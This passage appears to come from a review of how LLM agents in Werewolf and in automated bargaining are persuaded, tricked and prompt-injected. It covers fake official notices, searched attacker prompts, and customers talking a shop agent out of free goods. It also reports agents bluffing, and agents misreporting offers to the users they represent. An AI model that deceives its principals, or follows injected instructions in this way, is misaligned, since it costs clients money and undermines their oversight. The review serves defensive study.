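Practice with varied opponents seems to help. Among smaller models, one that had practiced with a varied group won 63% of its games against GPT-4o, compared with 44% for one that had practiced only against itself. These games do not show whether the varied practice also fixed the problem with Seer claims.

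A model can also learn to rely on its teammates' messages without training on any human games. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3 models to imitate the winning turns of other language models in Werewolf and two similar games. They then used reinforcement learning, with winning as the main reward. In Werewolf, Seers came to reveal what they had learned 63% of the time, up from 35%, and the share of votes in which all villagers agreed rose from 35% to 64%.

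This coordination helped the villagers a lot. After 180 training steps, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, and they won 36 of those. But the models had also started to copy each other. Across the six games that He and colleagues tested, the share of speeches that nearly repeated an earlier one rose from 19% to 52%, then fell back to 24% with more training.

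Following the Seer makes sense when the Seer is genuine, but if werewolves seldom posed as the Seer during training, the villagers would have had little reason to learn to check whether a Seer was genuine. The habit held up against one model that was not used in training, as the side searching for hidden players also won more often against it. But that model played normally and did not try to exploit the villagers' trust.

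Nobody appears to have tested models trained on human games of Werewolf, the similar game Avalon, or Diplomacy by changing one message while keeping the game state fixed, or by sending them scripted false claims. These models are the closest successors to Cicero's imitation model, and such a test exposed that model's weakness.

### Single messages and general language models

Related tests on general language models are more informative than ordinary game records, where it is hard to tell what a message caused. For example, *Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) analyzed 640 games in which language models had to find a hidden impostor. Players who used more persuasive phrases won less often (a correlation of −0.24), but this may be because players under suspicion have more need to defend themselves. Impostors also gave themselves away in 31 games, but the other players directly noticed in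 only 8 of them.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* They stopped recorded Werewolf games between language models just before one player accused or voiced suspicion of another. A model in the position of a villager rated both players from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf). It then saw the message and reported how much its view had changed, also from −3 to +3. Yang and colleagues repeated this with 1,224 messages and 40 models or model settings.

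The table shows how much more the models suspected the accused player afterwards. The last two columns cover only accusations made by werewolves:

| Earlier view of the accuser | Accuser was a villager, all models | Accuser was a werewolf, all models | Models up to 4 billion parameters | Models of at least 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
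| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.30 | −0.12 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that models believed a trusted werewolf as much as a trusted villager. This may be rational, because an observer should react equally to the same accusation from two players who seem equally trustworthy based on everything it has seen. The error may have come earlier, when the model decided to trust the werewolf.

The results for distrusted accusers are better evidence of gullibility. Small models became more suspicious of the accused player and less suspicious of the accuser, even when they already believed the accuser was a werewolf. The largest models became slightly less suspicious of the accused and slightly more suspicious of the accuser, so they were using their view of the accuser to judge the accusation.

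The test has two weaknesses. It measured beliefs rather than votes, and asking a model how much a message has changed its beliefs may make it more likely to report a change. A neutral message in the same place would show the size of this effect.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, did measure votes, but changed only the wording of messages. They had DeepSeek models play 30 games of Werewolf and saved the game state at the start of each day. They then replayed each day with one player's messages rewritten in simpler, more elaborate, blunter or friendlier language, trying to keep the content the same.

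In 4,335 replays, rewriting messages to be friendlier had no clear effect on other players' votes, which changed about as often as when the original messages were replayed. Villagers' trust in the speaker fell by 0.08 points on a ten-point scale, but this could be chance. The result does not contradict the finding that imitation agents in Diplomacy favor players who write to them often, because the replays varied the tone of messages and not their number.

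The replays also show why such experiments need a control. Even with the original messages, 14% to 16% of votes differed from the first playthrough, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. If one vote changes after one message in a Werewolf game is changed, that is almost no evidence that the message caused it. Cicero's developers could avoid this problem by reading their model's probabilities directly.

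Some experiments change too much at once to isolate the effect of a message. *MafiaScope* (2026) describes a tool that returns to a saved decision, replaces what a player says with one of 19 alternatives and continues the game. The alternatives can also change whom the player votes for, so a different winner may be due to the vote rather than the message.

The same method could test a model trained on human games if the experimenters kept the speaker's vote fixed. They could have a werewolf claim to be the Seer and accuse a villager, then compare the result with that of the same accusation made without the claim. Varying the number of Seer claims from one to four would test the weakness that Ye and colleagues noticed. If 15% of votes change by chance, detecting a rise to 25% would take roughly 250 votes per version of the message. Ye and colleagues planned to release their model for research,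 so a small team should be able to run the experiment.

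## Language models that bargain for buyers and sellers

An agent that bargains for a buyer or seller can lose someone's money by believing a false message, where a Diplomacy agent might lose supply centers. Companies have begun to automate this work. In 2022, Walmart started using an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts, as Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues note in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). If a message persuades such an agent to accept a worse deal, the person it represents loses the same amount whether the message worked through a spurious link or for some other reason.

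### Begging and insults

In an early test, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 bargain with each other, as reported in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* They told one copy to use a fixed tactic, either begging desperately or insulting and humiliating its opponent, and let it choose the words. Begging could raise its payoff by 20%. Insults were riskier. When the two copies had to agree on how to split $100, the hostile one got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. But some games ended with no deal and no money for either copy, so the hostile one averaged only about $49, much the same as without insults.

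GPT-4 could also lose money without any pressure. In a game of bargaining over a single item, the final price closely followed the seller's opening price (correlation 0.72). When the item was worth about ten times as much to the buyer as it cost the seller, GPT-4, as the buyer, offered more than the seller's opening price 41% of the time. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that this came from a tendency to treat bargaining as meeting in the middle. It looks like a habit learned from human bargaining, where meeting in the middle usually makes sense because the buyer wants to pay less than the seller asks.

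Newer models do better, and training by reward helps further. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters learned to buy products listed on Amazon. If the buyer has a budget B, the seller has a cost C and they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, for instance, the buyer gets 0.75 for a price of $35. It gets 0 if there is no deal and −1 if it offers more than its budget or breaks the format rules. During training, the seller was an untrained copy of the same model and could not sell below cost.

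The researchers then tested the buyer on 128 new products. They also instructed some sellers to beg, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse nearly every offer. The table shows average rewards:

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 (30B) | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| Same model before training | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |
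| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.354 | 0.345 | 0.089 | −0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 0.283 | 0.073 | −0.019 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.067 | −0.069 |

Against the begging seller, the trained buyer earned 0.695 and GPT-5.4 earned 0.380. GPT-5.4 seems to have earned less because it was a weaker bargainer to begin with, rather than because of the "artificial empathy" that the paper blames for general models' weak results against this seller. GPT-5.4 earned only 0.02 less against the begging seller than against a neutral one, while the trained buyer earned 0.07 less. The insulting seller reduced each buyer's earnings by about 0.27. Training therefore produced a much better bargainer, but not clearly one that gives up less under pressure.

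The sellers' instructions may also have changed their prices. A seller that refuses nearly every offer will do well even if its words persuade nobody, and an insulting seller may also concede less. To isolate persuasion, researchers could keep the seller's price offers fixed and rewrite only the accompanying messages.

This training better protects a buyer against pushy sellers, but it also teaches the buyer to bluff. In one example, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 but opened at $10 and later claimed it could go no higher than $30, which the seller accepted. The untrained model had opened at $50 and quickly raised its offer to the full $56.

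### Attackers rewarded only for profit

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had the attacker find its own tactics, unlike a begging seller, which uses one tactic whether or not it works. The attacker was GPT-5.2. A program rewrote its instructions, tried each version against a fixed target model and kept the versions that earned the most. This method did not need a list of known attacks or a judge to decide what counted as manipulation. The trained attackers in Deal or No Deal also learned from scores alone, but here the search changed only the attacker's instructions.

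Wang and colleagues used four games: splitting 100 units of money, bidding in a sealed auction, agreeing on the price of a sale, and paying for a shared project. In the splitting game, each side has costs of 30, so a deal leaves a combined profit of 40. A player who refuses gets 0. The table shows average profits over 20 games per target:

| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target after search | Target with added rules |
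|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Every target lost money on average, although refusing would have cost nothing. For the first five, the two profits after the search add up to 40, so these models accepted a deal in every game. GPT-5.2's add up to only 26, so it must have accepted about 13 of the 20 deals, losing about 20 on each.

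The attacker's profit also rose in the other games, against all six targets. In the shared project, which cost 100 and was worth 70 to each player, GPT-OSS-120B paid the entire cost every time. In the auction, the attacker often won an item worth 30 for almost nothing.

The successful messages included fake notices from auditors or organizers, false explanations of the rules, invented deadlines and spending limits, and some ordinary haggling. Wang and colleagues emphasize that the attacker relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the model. But many of their examples are written as official notices that order the target to accept. Some of the losses therefore probably come from models following instructions they should have ignored, rather than from poor bargaining.

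To defend the targets, Wang and colleagues gave each one its worst games, had it summarize its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the rules to its instructions. All six then made a profit in the splitting game, but much less than the roughly 20 they had earned before the search.

This result applies only to the attacker that produced those games. For new attackers, the paper offers one sentence of "preliminary evidence", without figures, that most of the defended targets held up while a minority needed more rounds of training. As with KataGo, a retrained attacker might still win, so the defense remains unproven.

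### Agents that advise and decide for a client

An opponent can also mislead an agent through the evidence it uses to decide. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoyalAgent-Bench, a set of 10,298 test and training cases. In some, the agent must choose an investment or a product for a client after reading both genuine information and manipulative content, such as invented endorsements or false urgency. The right decision is the one the genuine information supports. In others, the agent deals with an opponent who tries to work out the client's private information, such as a budget.

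| Model | Right decisions | With a prompt about loyalty | After training | Private information leaked | Leaked after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 87.4% | | 11.3% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.1% | 82.6% | | 19.3% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 64.1% | 71.3% | 37.0% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.7% | 73.2% | 65.7% | 57.7% | 19.0% |
| Marin-8B | 51.6% | 54.4% | 80.5% | 56.6% | 13.0% |

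Training used reinforcement learning. For decisions, the reward was

R = −1 + 1.5D + 0.5F,

where D is 1 for the right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and F is the degree to which genuine evidence supported the agent's stated reasons. A right decision for bad reasons therefore earned 0.5 instead of 1. For private information, the reward was the agent's progress on its task minus half the leakage.

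The main results include no comparison without the manipulative content, so they don't show how many decisions that content changed. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 16% of cases, but it might have made some of these mistakes anyway. Huang and colleagues found that their trained models often rejected the false claims and then reasoned badly about the true ones.

Training reduced leakage more clearly than it improved decisions. Leakage matters in bargaining because a seller who knows the buyer's budget can charge close to it without any trickery. Against a different opponent, Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the trained models kept 82% to 87% of their reduction in leakage. There was no such test for decisions. The manipulative content was fixed in advance and came from the same process as the training cases, so nobody searched for content that would still fool the trained models.

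### A simulated market and a competition

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation from Microsoft, had language models order meals or hire contractors for customers. Some businesses competed with honest ones by filling their descriptions with fake awards, made-up reviews, alarming claims about competitors or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely affected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to influence, and prompt injections often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business.

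However, all the models strongly favored whichever business made the first proposal, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant to manipulation, chose it every time in some tests. This cost the customer nothing when the proposals were equally good, but a business that knew about the bias could exploit it by replying instantly with a worse offer, so even a buyer that rejects every lie can overpay.

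Vaccaro and colleagues showed how well one set of instructions can work against many opponents. Their 253 participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which bargained with each other in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and were told they could walk away.

The entry that claimed the most value used a prompt injection to make opponents reveal what they would accept, then pressed them whenever they offered less. It did not win the competition, because the ranking also counted how opponents felt about the negotiation, and it scored in the bottom 4% on that measure. A real buyer would care about such ratings only if they affected later deals. Agents in the competition had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they could not refuse to deal with an agent that had cheated before.

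The overall winner prepared carefully before each negotiation and had safeguards to keep opponents from reading its plans. It reached a deal in 81% of negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of agents. It apparently did not have to bargain timidly or with hostility to protect itself from manipulation.

### Trials with real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop for the company's staff. The goods and money were real, and many customers tried to trick it. Anthropic reports that during the first phase, customers persuaded it to give them numerous discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube.

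For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and added an AI manager to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity took another form. The manager rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same blind spots.

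In a trick similar to the false thanks in Diplomacy, an employee claimed without evidence that everyone in their part of the company had voted for a certain name for the manager, and the shopkeeper accepted the claim. Unlike the Diplomacy model, the shopkeeper may have had no record that contradicted what it was told.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal journalists test the system. They talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). These trials are strong evidence that determined people can talk such an agent out of its goods, but a poor guide to the average loss per customer. Most shoppers don't test a shop that persistently, and even Anthropic's staff eventually tired of asking for discounts.

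A buyer or seller can also lose money when nobody is cheating. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers in a week of bargaining over employees' belongings. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* puts the total value of the deals at just over $4,000, or about $22 each. Sellers with the stronger model, Opus, received $2.68 more per item than those with the weaker Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average price, yet people with the weaker agent did not clearly notice a disadvantage.

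### Losses by companies

Outside such trials, documented cases of someone using persuasion to take a company's money through its bargaining agent are hard to find. Hughes's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a car dealer withdrew its AI chatbot's buy-back offer because it was too generous. The customer had thought he was haggling with a human BMW salesman, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026). An offer like this could come from a pricing error as easily as from skillful haggling, and the customer, not the dealer, lost out when the dealer withdrew it.

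Companies can't rely on being able to do this. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay when their chatbots invent policies. These losses result from the chatbots' own errors and don't require a manipulative customer. Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) explains that legal protection is also unclear for people whose shopping agents make costly mistakes.

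The lack of clear cases is only weak evidence that persuasion is harmless in practice. A company may not notice that a customer used a script, and if it does, it has little reason to publicize it. Most companies also may not yet let an agent make expensive commitments on its own.

### What limits the damage

A price floor is the simplest protection because ordinary software can enforce it whatever the model has agreed to. The sale game in Wang and colleagues' study shows how much it would help. The item cost the seller 40 and was worth 80 to the attacking buyer. After the search, the attacker's average profit ranged from 37 to 60, depending on the target. GPT-OSS-120B did worst, selling the item for about 20 on average, half its cost.

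A price floor of 40 would have limited the attacker to making at most 40. It had made only 18 to 29 before the search, so it could still have gained a lot from manipulation. A floor keeps the seller from losing money on a sale, but the seller can still give away its whole profit. The floor also has to cover refunds and credits, as Anthropic's shop showed.

An attentive human approver can catch both kinds of bad deal. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with and without a simulated user who advised the agent and had to approve the final deal. An active user raised the agent's payoff by 13.7% on average, and one who gave advice only at the start raised it by 7.0%. With a user who just told the agent to carry on, the payoff fell by 0.3%. The study does not measure protection against attacks, because the opponents had no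 instructions to manipulate anyone, but a person who approves everything is unlikely to stop an attack.

The person approving a deal also has to know what happened in the negotiation. Users in the study could not see it, and in 14.3% of games their own agent misled them or put unjustified pressure on them. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. An approval screen should therefore show the actual offer and the relevant cost or market price, not just the agent's summary. One of the most effective changes in Anthropic's shop was to make the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

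The right to walk away helps an agent only if it recognizes a bad deal. GPT-5.2 walked away in about a third of the splitting games, and the other targets never did. In simple cases, a separate program could make this decision by calculating the profit and rejecting any deal below a set minimum. This is much harder when the deal includes services, delivery dates or future promises, because the program would have to estimate their value.

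An attacker's most important advantage may be the number of attempts. If a trick works 2% of the time and failure has no penalty, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker can also use the failures to improve the trick. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the search tried at most about 60 versions of the attacker's instructions per target, a small number for a program. Anyone can return to a company's chatbot, whereas Cicero's anonymous opponents could not easily find it again after a game.

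A script that succeeds against one agent may also work against others. If a thousand shops use the same model with similar instructions, one person can find a weakness and share it with customers of every shop. The negotiation competition supports this concern, since a single set of instructions did well against a large field of agents running on one model. It does not show whether those instructions would work against a different model. Wang and colleagues' results don't show this either, because they searched separately for each target.

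Sellers can make it harder to trick an agent repeatedly by requiring an account before bargaining, limiting the number of negotiations per customer and pausing automatic sales after several unusually cheap deals. These measures reduce how often one trick can work before a person notices, though they don't make the agent harder to fool in a single conversation. They matter most for small purchases, where one bad deal costs little and nobody checks every sale.
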